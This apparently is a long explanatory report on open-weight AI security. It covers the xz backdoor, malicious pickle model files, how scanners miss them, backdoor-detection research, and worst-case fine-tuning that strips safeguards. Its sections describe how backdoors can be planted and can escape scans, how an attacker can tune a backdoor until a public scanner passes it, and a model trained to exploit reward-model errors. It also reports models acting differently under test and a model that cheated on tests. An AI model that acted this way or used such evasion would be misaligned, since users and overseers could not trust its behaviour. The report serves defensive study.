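Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor in xz without setting out to audit it. He noticed that remote logins on his Debian machines were using a lot of processing power, and that a tool for finding memory errors was reporting problems in xz. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), he reports that a failed login took 0.299 seconds without the backdoor and 0.807 seconds with it. He traced the delay to code hidden in xz. He alerted Debian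 privately on 28 March, less than five weeks after the first compromised release, and the public a day later. By then, few systems outside test versions of Linux had installed a compromised release.

Openness helped most after Freund became suspicious. He could compare the archive with the repository and point to the line that appeared only in the archive. He described himself as "not a security researcher", but others could continue his analysis, and one of them soon extracted the hidden code. Debian withdrew the compromised version on the day it heard from him. Within a week, Cox explained the attacker's script line by line in *The xz attack shell script* (2024). Part of Freund's work was tracing the machine code as it ran, which he could also have done with a closed program, but showing how the code got there would have been much harder.

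Reading the source did not lead to the first detection, however, and probably would not have. Kekäläinen concluded that a careful Debian packager using the best available tools could not reasonably have spotted the attack while importing the new release. Projects often add test files without much explanation, and even legitimate build scripts are hard to read. The only clue he found in the altered script was its version number, which was 30 instead of the genuine file's 3. He still believes open-source software is the only kind people can trust, because outsiders can't audit closed-source software. But he thinks that without the half-second delay, the backdoor would most likely have gone unnoticed for months or years.

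Publication may have helped the attacker a little. In late February another programmer publicly proposed a change that would have stopped the login program from loading xz, and one security researcher suspects this prompted Jia Tan to hurry.

Comparing the archive with the repository is an unreliable defence because the two normally differ. Developers add ready-made build scripts and manuals to the archive so that users need fewer tools. In a later, legitimate release of xz, one such script was 26,434 lines long. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* (2025) argues that people should not have to audit these additions when they could be reading the actual source. If a project makes the archive reproducible, as PostgreSQL has done, anyone can generate it from the repository and check that its fingerprint matches that of the published archive.

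Julien Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, proposes a check that doesn't depend on the project's cooperation. He built xz once from the release archive and once from the repository, then compared the resulting programs. The two builds of the compromised version were identical at first, because the attacker's script activated the backdoor only on systems that resembled Debian or Fedora, and Malka was using another version of Linux. After he changed one setting to imitate Fedora, the affected file measured 258 kilobytes when built from the archive and 210 when built from the repository. The check therefore works only if someone runs it under the conditions that activate the backdoor.

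### Model files that run code

People who download an AI model usually get files of weights and load them with a standard program. With some file formats, loading the file can run an attacker's code. The best-known is pickle, the standard way of saving objects in Python, the language that most AI developers use. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and the instructions can include fetching any Python function and running it. An attacker can add an instruction that runs a command on the user's computer when the file is loaded, before the user has asked the model anything.

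Hugging Face introduced a safer format, safetensors, in 2022. It stores only the values of the weights, so a file cannot make the computer run a function. Independent security firms have audited it. The format prevents attacks during loading but does not affect what the weights do afterwards, so a safetensors file can still contain a model with a backdoor in its weights.

Pickle files are still common. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found them in 44.9% of the Hugging Face model repositories that had at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in only 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The first figure covers repositories of any age and the second only new ones, so the difference doesn't measure how much pickle use has fallen. The figures suggest that developers now choose safer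 formats for most new models, while many older pickle files stay in use. The pickle files in the newer sample include some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular had 7.2 million downloads a month.

Hugging Face scans pickle files and shows the result on the model's page. Such scanners compare the functions a file would call with lists of safe or dangerous ones. But harmless models sometimes need functions that an attacker could also use. In tests by Qin and colleagues, the scanner that Hugging Face uses wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless files, or about 25%. Of the 8,859 scanned files in their sample from the site, 2,998 carried a "caution" label and 21 were marked "unsafe", though Qin and colleagues classed all 21 as harmless. A user who sees warnings on a third of files, most of them from reputable developers, will probably start to ignore them.

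Scanners also miss real attacks. An attacker can pack the instructions in a kind of archive that the AI software opens but that none of the three scanners Qin and colleagues tested could read. An attacker can also have the file first alter a lookup table in Python, so that a harmless-looking reference later leads to a dangerous function. Hugging Face's scanner caught these attacks, but another scanner missed them all and the third failed to scan the files. Qin and colleagues built a scanner that follows the instructions step by step without carrying out the dangerous ones, then assesses what each function is for. It caught all 92 malicious files in their test set and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. It may do less well in use, because they also designed the test set and attackers have not yet had time to adapt.

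Refusing to run unexpected functions is safer than trying to recognise bad files. PyTorch, the most widely used AI library, has done this by default since late 2024, allowing only a short list of functions. Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% of 1,426 popular repositories offering only pickle files contained at least one model that PyTorch would refuse to load under this default. Some libraries switch the protection off so that their models work. Kellas and colleagues' tool instead reads a library's source code to work out which functions its models need, and blocks the rest. It stopped all 84 malicious models in their tests and loaded 79.8% of the harmless ones. The tool can check model files against the library's code because that code is published.

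Attackers use these weaknesses. Researchers have found pickle files on Hugging Face that collected details about the victim's computer, stole login credentials or opened a connection that let the attacker control the machine. Kellas and colleagues cite a study that found the rate of malicious uploads rose fivefold in a year. They also list methods that attackers have brought over from ordinary software, such as typosquatting, which means publishing a file under a name that differs from a well-known one by a letter or two.

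These findings do not conflict with the absence of confirmed malware among the 21 "unsafe" files, because Qin and colleagues studied only repositories with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and an imitation can do damage with far fewer. Someone who downloads a popular model from its developer's own page therefore runs much less risk than someone who picks an unfamiliar copy from search results.

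### What a signature proves

A developer can help users avoid imitations of a model by signing it. The developer uses a secret key to compute a signature from the model file, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If the check succeeds, the file is exactly the one that the holder of the secret key signed. But an impostor can also sign files with their own key. As Kekäläinen points out for software, users still have to find out whose key it is, for example from the developer's website.

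A signature also can't show that the key's holder is honest. Jia Tan signed the compromised xz archives, so they passed signature checks. On the day of Freund's message, the engineer Anthony Liguori (2024) warned in *Re: backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma* against trusting even the older archives on the project's site, because the attacker could have altered and re-signed them.

A fuller record of provenance would also state which data, code and earlier model a developer used to make the file. This would help users trace a bad model to its source, but they would have to trust the developer for most of the information. Many copies no longer match the original's fingerprint or signature, because converting a model from pickle to safetensors, or compressing it to run on a smaller computer, produces a different file. People who use an open model through a hosting company never receive the file,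 so they cannot take its fingerprint and have to trust the company to run the model it names.

### Why outsiders can't rebuild the weights

Fingerprints and signatures can show that a user has the same weights as everyone else, but not that the weights came from the training the developer described. With software, people can use a reproducible build to check that a program came from its published source code. The equivalent for a model would be to repeat the training and compare the resulting weights, which is impossible for nearly all open-weight models.

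The most common obstacle is missing training data, as with Kimi K3. Outsiders also need the exact procedure, including the order of the training examples and the random numbers that set the starting weights. Even if a developer published all of this, outsiders would need thousands of specialised chips and weeks or months to retrain a leading model, whereas compiling xz takes a few minutes on a laptop.

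Even someone with the data, the procedure and the chips would probably fail to get matching fingerprints. Computers round the results of calculations, so the order of the steps can affect the outcome. With the usual number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. During training, many chips add up numbers in an order that can vary from one run to the next, and each tiny difference affects every later step. Developers can force a fixed order, but this slows training, and an outsider would still need the same kind of chips and software to get a match.

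The Open Source Initiative's standard of a "substantially equivalent" system is sensible for people who want to learn from a model or improve it, but too weak for catching a planted fault. Wheeler's check works because two compilers that nobody has tampered with must give identical results, so a single differing bit is suspicious. The same check doesn't work for training, because two runs can differ in almost every weight even without tampering.

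Olmo 3 comes closest to allowing a real check. An outsider could start from one of its published checkpoints, repeat a short stretch of the training and see whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. This would take far less computing than a full run and could expose large-scale lies about the training data. It would be much less useful for detecting a small deliberate change, because the examiner would have to distinguish its effect from the differences that rounding produces anyway.

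## Searching model weights for hidden behaviour

Outsiders who cannot repeat a model's training can still examine its finished weights. They can record what every neuron (a small unit of arithmetic in the network) does with a given input, then switch some neurons off and see how the output changes. But anyone who hides a behaviour in the weights can choose a triggering input that nobody else is likely to try.

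### A network small enough to read

Suppose that a bank vault has two keys, and that an alarm should sound when someone turns exactly one of them. A programmer could write this rule in a line. A neural network can apply it with some arithmetic:

```
a = max(0, x + y)
b = max(0, x + y - 1)
alarm = a - 2*b
```

Here `x` is 1 if someone has turned the first key and 0 if not, and `y` is the same for the second key. The neurons `a` and `b` each add up their inputs and output the total, or 0 if the total is negative. The alarm sounds when the last line comes to 1.

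| Keys turned | a | b | alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| both | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A weights file would store this network as the list 1, 1, 1, 1, −1, 1, −2. No single number represents "exactly one". Changing the −2 to −1 makes the alarm also sound when both keys are turned, but that effect depends on the other six numbers. The list 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 2, −4 differs in every number but gives the same answer in every case. Someone comparing the two files line by line could therefore wrongly conclude that the networks behave differently.

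With seven numbers, a reader can work through the arithmetic or try every combination of keys. Neither is possible for a language model. A model like Kimi K3 has trillions of weights, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 possible prompts of just 20 tokens. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* contrasts this with ordinary software, where engineers can review every path through a critical program.

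Researchers came to believe that AI models represent concepts with combinations of neurons, rather than with one neuron for each concept as they had first hoped. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a made-up example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". To untangle such combinations, researchers train a second model, called a sparse autoencoder, on the first model's activations (the outputs of its neurons). The autoencoder rewrites these as a longer list of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing.

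### What theory rules out

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors would escape any practical test. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which the company can use to work out how to change small details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The bank can test the model on its own records, but it will practically never come across such an altered application by chance.

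Here, a backdoor is "undetectable" if no checker with a realistic amount of computing time can do noticeably better than guessing when asked whether a model was trained honestly or given a backdoor.

The proof applies to every classifier (any model that sorts inputs into categories) if the checker can only send the model inputs and read its answers. It relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. To find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, the checker would in effect have to forge a signature. This guarantee does not extend to a checker who has the weights and can look at how the model arrives at its answers.

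For a checker who has the weights, the proof covers only two simple training methods. Both pass the data through a layer of random numbers and train what comes after it. The dishonest company follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and cheats only in how it picks the random numbers. Even with the weights, the training data and the random numbers, the checker can't detect the backdoor without solving a problem that cryptographers believe no computer can solve in a reasonable time. For one method, the problem concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the other, it is the "planted clique" problem of finding a group of points, all connected to one another, hidden in a large random network.

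Repeating the training exactly would not expose this backdoor, because the same random numbers would produce it again. The bank would have to supply the random numbers, or have several parties generate them jointly, and then make the company prove that it used them. Goldwasser and colleagues note that such a proof takes considerably more computing than the training. The proof also helps less if the bank lets the company choose the training method.

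"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" concludes that under standard cryptographic assumptions "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". That claim is broader than the paper's proof when the checker has the weights. The proof leaves open whether anyone could plant an undetectable backdoor in a language model, whose developers train all of its layers, and it doesn't show that real attackers use backdoors of this kind. Like Rice's theorem about programs, the result rules out a test that always works, but tests that often work are still possible.

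### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to remove backdoors that nobody has detected. It compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

They illustrate the method with a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers but gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. Because 20 + 30 may be one of those questions, someone who wants the answer can avoid asking it directly. They pick a random number, say 7, ask for 20 + 7 and 30 − 7, and then ask for the sum of the two answers, 27 + 23. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85). If they repeat this with many different random numbers, the most common result will almost certainly be 50. Corrupting the answer to 20 + 30 doesn't help an attacker, because the user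 never asks that question.

The method works because addition has a known structure, so people can reach the same answer by asking different questions. The proofs for machine learning models require the true answers to follow a fairly simple pattern, such as one close to a linear or polynomial formula. Some numerical predictions may fit such a pattern, but nobody has a formula like that for what a chatbot should reply or what code an assistant should write. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models. The method only requires asking the model questions, so customers of a closed model could use it too.

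Simpler ways of cleaning a model are less dependable. One is to train the model a little further, but the 2022 paper shows that backdoors based on signatures can survive this. Another is to add random noise to each input to mask the trigger. This works only if the user knows roughly how large the attacker's changes to the input are, and an attacker who expects the noise can prepare for it.

### Scanning for backdoors

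The largest effort to find backdoors in practice was TrojAI, which IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, announced in 2019 and later extended to language models. Its teams examined finished models and had no control over their training, like someone who downloads an open model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches.

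Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, and it did best on small models when the teams had similar models to compare with. In large models, a backdoor changes the overall statistics too little to stand out. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would make the model misbehave in the way an attacker might want. It needs much more computing but was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew. However, Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods obsolete for the largest language models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. Methods that worked on image models also often failed on language models until their developers substantially reworked them.

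The teams also kept finding triggers that nobody had planted. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit this much as they would a backdoor. OpenAI's work on activation atlases had similarly shown that an image model distinguished woks from frying pans partly by the presence of noodles, and adding noodles to the corner of a picture fooled it 45% of the time. Finding a trigger is therefore weak evidence that the developer was dishonest. Unplanted triggers also make a scanner's false-alarm rate hard to define, since an alarm about a model that nobody tampered with may still point to a real weakness.

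Detection is much easier once the trigger is known. One TrojAI group took 40 language models with planted backdoors and recorded their activations on prompts that did and did not set off the backdoor. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and a linear probe scores new prompts by how far their activations lie along it. The group measured how often a probe gave a higher score to a prompt that set off the backdoor than to one that did not. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe 1. The best probe for each backdoor scored 0.935 on average, with a median of 0.993. The probes did worst, averaging 0.865, on models whose training examples had placed the attacker's chosen response at a random point after the trigger.

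These scores don't show that probes can find unknown backdoors. The researchers needed examples of each trigger to build the probe, and someone inspecting an unfamiliar model has none. In a separate test, they trained a sparse autoencoder on a model whose trigger was the word "playfully", to see whether one of its features represented the backdoor. They found differences between the backdoored model and a clean one, but the same differences appeared with harmless text, so the test was inconclusive.

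*LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, had more success with autoencoders. The researchers gave language models of 1 billion and 8 billion weights a harmless backdoor that made them continue an English text in French or German when it contained certain phrases. Features from the autoencoders separated prompts with the trigger from others almost perfectly. The researchers could also suppress the switch of language by turning off features in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of the network adds its result. However, the features that responded to the trigger were not always the ones that caused the switch, so someone who finds a feature that responds to a suspicious phrase still has to show that it affects what the model does. Here too, the researchers knew the triggers from the start.

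Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner, from 2026, searches for backdoors without being given the trigger or the attacker's goal. It relies on language models' tendency to memorise parts of their training data, which may include the examples an attacker used to plant the backdoor. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner tries to extract these examples from the model and looks for pieces of text that recur in them. It then ranks these pieces by how they change the model's output and its attention, meaning how strongly the model draws on each part of the text. The scanner recovered a working trigger for most but not all of six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code. It offers no formal guarantee and may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

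*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's starting assumption on a different backdoor, triggered by text that shows an obsession with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. The researchers let the model write 512 short texts freely, and only one was related to the backdoor. It asked why the fourth Harry Potter book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have triggered the backdoor. The researchers' own scoring method ranked this text second, between two meaningless strings of numbers, so a person reading the top results would have had a clue. The experiment tested only the sampling step, not the whole scanner, and used a trigger with no fixed wording. But an attacker who knows how the scanner works can choose such a trigger.

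### Looking for a hidden aim

A scanner looks for an input that changes the model's behaviour, but a model can also have a hidden aim that influences many of its answers. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic trained a model to have such an aim and asked four teams that did not know the aim to investigate the model.

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a separate model that scores their answers. The researchers taught their model about a set of made-up errors in reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate, and trained it to exploit some of them. The model then also exploited errors that it had been taught about but not trained to exploit. Its hidden objective was to produce whatever reward models would score highly, based on what it had learned about them, even where users would not want it.

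Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found its hidden aim. They used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to reveal the aim. The fourth team could only prompt the model and did not find the aim.

This is good evidence that deeper access helps, though four teams are a small sample. It is less clear how much of the success came from having the weights. The training data contained documents describing the made-up errors, which a team could find by searching. Most open-weight releases include no training data, and a developer with something to hide would leave such documents out. Since every team examined the same altered model, the exercise could not measure how often an audit would report a hidden aim in a model that has none.

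### How far researchers can read a model

Better interpretability could make it easier to find hidden behaviour without knowing its trigger or happening on the right prompt. For years, the field's most ambitious goal was to explain a whole network by breaking it into understandable parts. Two leading teams have now moved away from that goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and others, December 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team had already turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediately useful work. Anthropic's team announced a similar shift on 3 December 2026.

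In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's team now favours research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only a model's output may miss problems. The team also has to investigate real incidents, in which it matters what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its activations into text is going better. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* introduced one method for this in May 2026. Anthropic already uses such tools for some of its monitoring, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

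Cammarata takes a more hopeful view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October by Goodfire, an American start-up. The paper argues that networks were never as tangled as researchers thought. A well-known example of tangling was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata looked at the pictures again and found that the neuron responded to V-shapes, which both have. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and the paper calls each direction a "pole". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023 Cammarata's project at OpenAI had judged only 1.7% of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL, to be interpretable.

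The two figures come from different models and standards, and thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against comparing them directly. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* offers a fairer comparison, reporting that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL and now finds one main meaning for about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons. Much of the change therefore comes from better tools and a different idea of what counts as one meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks that idea is too loose. In IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Nanda calls the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture".

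Other research supports part of Cammarata's case. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that individual neurons describe a model's computation as compactly as the features of a sparse autoencoder do. If so, researchers may not need sparse autoencoders, which have given disappointing results. Different teams using them on the same AI found different features, and a feature that seemed to represent "God" could also respond to text unrelated to religion.

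Nanda's other objection, that knowing a neuron's main job doesn't guarantee knowing everything it does, matters more to someone looking for a backdoor. A neuron that detects pointed objects could, in combination with one that detects socks, be part of a harmful plan. Researchers usually work out a neuron's job from the text that makes it respond most strongly, but an attacker picks a trigger that almost never occurs in ordinary text. In a model with a million neurons, the 2–4% that Cammarata cannot yet explain would come to tens of thousands if each pole were a separate neuron, more than enough for one hidden rule.

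Interpretability tools can also find things that aren't there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis at the time found brain activity that seemed to track the people's emotions. Several widely used interpretability methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, likewise produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test every explanation against alternatives such as these random networks. For an audit, this would mean running the same tools on comparable models that nobody has tampered with and counting the false alarms.

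### Who can run these tests

Outside researchers need the weights for nearly all of this work. TrojAI began its work on language models only after Meta released the weights of LLaMA in February 2023. Goodfire studied two open-weight models, Qwen3-32B and Kimi K3. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) regrets that nobody outside the companies can tell whether Goodfire's findings hold for closed models with unpublished designs.

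Open weights also let people build on one another's results. Neuronpedia, a public library for interpretability research, announced in November that it had data on 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million explanations from its community (*The Residual Stream*, 2026). Anthropic also contributes, though its own models are closed. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved tool for reading the concepts a model uses partway through its reasoning. They published the code and a demonstration on a Qwen model.

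A developer that keeps its weights private can run the same tests on its own models, and it also has the training data. It could give selected auditors access to the weights without publishing them, and their audit might go deeper than one by outsiders who have only the weights. But the developer would choose the auditors and might have a say in what they publish. With an open model, a researcher who distrusts an earlier audit can repeat it without anyone's permission.

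### What a clean result means

Suppose a site hosts 10,000 models, 100 of which have backdoors. A scanner catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the other models. It passes 9,405 models without backdoors and 20 with them, so a model that passes has about a 1 in 470 chance of having a backdoor, compared with 1 in 100 before the scan. A flagged model has only about a 14% chance of having one, because there are 495 false alarms and only 80 correct flags.

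The calculation assumes that attackers' backdoors resemble the ones the scanner's developers used to measure the 80%. If the scanner is public, an attacker can run it on their own model and keep changing the backdoor until the model passes. If all 100 attackers did this, a model that passed would still have about a 1 in 100 chance of containing a backdoor. A clean result is therefore better evidence against flaws and careless tampering than against tampering by a capable attacker who expected the scan.

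Testing a model's behaviour has similar limits. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that no developer can test a model in every situation it might meet, so developers have to infer how it will behave in the rest. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. In one OpenAI study, models that often tried to work out what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, not less often, as one might fear. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models.

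A clean result means that specific tests on one file did not find the kinds of hidden behaviour they were designed to find. How strong this evidence is depends on how often the same tests have caught backdoors that other people planted, and how often they have raised false alarms. A clean result does not rule out a backdoor or show that a later fine-tuned version would pass. It also does not reduce the risk of misuse, which requires no hidden behaviour.

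## Testing what a published model can be changed into

A scan or audit examines one file, but anyone with a model's weights can retrain the model and run it without the surrounding filters. People can remove the safeguards on open-weight models quickly and cheaply, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. Testing only the published version therefore understates the risk.

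Testing only the published version of a model can make a refusal look like a lack of ability. OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on long questions about creating biological threats. The published version scored zero because it declined to answer. After OpenAI retrained it, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this work and notes that developers of other open models had estimated possible harm from how often the released version refused unsafe prompts.

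Refusals matter less in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders ask for much the same work. gpt-oss-120b never refused OpenAI's hacking tests, even before retraining. A year later, the security company Irregular tested the published version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), the model refused none and completed three, the strongest result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Testing a model like that without retraining it reveals much of the danger, but not how much further training could add.

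### Altered copies in circulation

In October 2026, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported that Hugging Face listed more than 8,000 models under one search term for versions with their safeguards removed. Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS that every open-weight model has such a version.

The count is rough. A search for a single term misses copies that are private or labelled differently, and it may count one model several times if people have uploaded it in several sizes and formats. If Hugging Face tightened its rules on altered models, the number of listings could fall without any change in the number of models in use.

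A listing also doesn't show how often people use a model, or for what. Some may want one for legitimate security work, which is why Hugging Face's staff turned to an open model in July. The count is better evidence that people routinely alter models, so a developer should assume someone will alter any model it publishes.

### How a worst-case test works

A developer can't take back published weights, so it needs to find out before release what other people could turn the model into. In a worst-case test, the developer tries to make a harmful version itself.

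The testers choose a harm they can measure, such as helping a novice to create a known biological threat. They then specify the attacker's skills, data and computing budget. Without a stated budget, the "worst case" has no limit, since someone with enough money could train a dangerous model from scratch. The testers train the model to get better at the harmful task in a secure setting and keep the resulting weights private.

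Finally, they compare the retrained model with a fixed level of ability that they consider too dangerous, which gives the absolute risk. They also compare it with the models people can already get, which gives the marginal risk, or how much risk the release would add.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025. Its safety framework tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Wallace and colleagues tested biology and cybersecurity but left out self-improvement because the model was not close to the danger level OpenAI calls "High" in that area. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

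The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, could collect specialist data and could spend between $1 million and $10 million on computing, but could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. They simulated this attacker using OpenAI's most effective training methods.

They compared the result with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had already judged below High. In biology, they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might get from a closed model by evading its safeguards.

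| Biology test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against the open models |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that experts rarely write down | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Mistakes in published lab procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long questions about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Mistakes in unpublished lab procedures | Worse | Clearly better |

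The retrained model remained below expert level at finding mistakes in lab procedures, even though some of its training targeted that weakness. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access.

Retraining did little to improve the model's performance in cybersecurity. The model was trained on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, but its gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error, and it still scored below o3. Without hints, no model could complete an attack on any of five simulated networks. Most of the failures had little to do with hacking and happened because the model managed its time badly, struggled with its tools or dropped promising approaches too soon.

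Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. Someone searching downloaded code for flaws could let the model try that many times, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

The study's result on filtered training data was disappointing. OpenAI had screened the open model's training data for dangerous biology and cut several biology datasets by about half, but it had not made the same cuts for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. Versions of the two models that no longer refused requests did about equally well in biology.

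Wallace and colleagues suggest that if the cuts made so little difference, attackers may not quickly gain much by training the model on more biology. But they also list restoring the removed documents as one way to possibly make it more capable. Halving a dataset is mild filtering, and UK AISI reports better results from removing harmful material.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area, even after this training. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. These findings contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

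### The baseline, the attacker and the judge

The conclusion about marginal risk depended partly on timing. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the testers at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, which the retrained version generally beat. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the testing, and gpt-oss did not stand out against them. If OpenAI had finished a few weeks earlier, the same model would have looked like a bigger advance over existing open models.

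The comparison was also uneven, because OpenAI retrained its own model but not the others. Wallace and colleagues reply that this makes their conclusion more cautious, since the other models' true worst case is higher than the scores show. That addresses the unevenness, but not the problem of small increases adding up across releases. Suppose a score of 100 is dangerous, the best open model scores 80, and each new release scores 4 points more than the last. Every developer can truthfully say its model adds little, yet the fifth release reaches 100. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

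A developer can also choose a very permissive baseline. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reports that when Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the company said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Closed models set that frontier, so an open model could be far better at hacking than any earlier open model and still meet Moonshot's aim.

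Another objection is that attackers keep improving after the test. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used simple tools and a fairly small set of training tasks, and that better ones might have raised the scores. People also find new uses for a model once they have it. In October 2026, about two months after Z.ai released GLM-5.3, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the model had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users.

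One reply is that few attackers can match OpenAI's training methods, so the test already allowed for some improvement in attackers' methods. Another is that by the time attackers have better methods, they will probably prefer a newer model. The second reply holds for gpt-oss today, but the newer model then needs its own worst-case test.

Developers also judge their own models. OpenAI set the danger level, did the training and decided on the release, but it asked SecureBio, the AI evaluation organisation METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they marked as urgent. It declined, for example, to repeat all the tests with a stronger set-up, because it expected little gain. The reviewers improved the study, and SecureBio's tests gave a partial check on the results.

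Chinese developers have made similar judgments about their own models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August to test and strengthen its safeguards. Moonshot removed hacking-related data from K3.1 Pro's training. The model scored 81.0% on the company's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions. These scores measure the precautions' effect on the published model, but not how much of the lost ability further training could restore.

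Outsiders can run their own tests once the weights are public. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic altered a copy of GLM-5.3 and found it could weaken the model's refusals while preserving most of its normal abilities. However, Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the model's developer, and by the time it ran the test, nobody could recall the weights.

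Government testers have less at stake commercially and sometimes get access earlier. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published results for Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives no results for a retrained version, so it was not a worst-case test.

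### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between open and closed models affects both the baseline for such tests and the time defenders have to prepare. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the gap as a window in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards.

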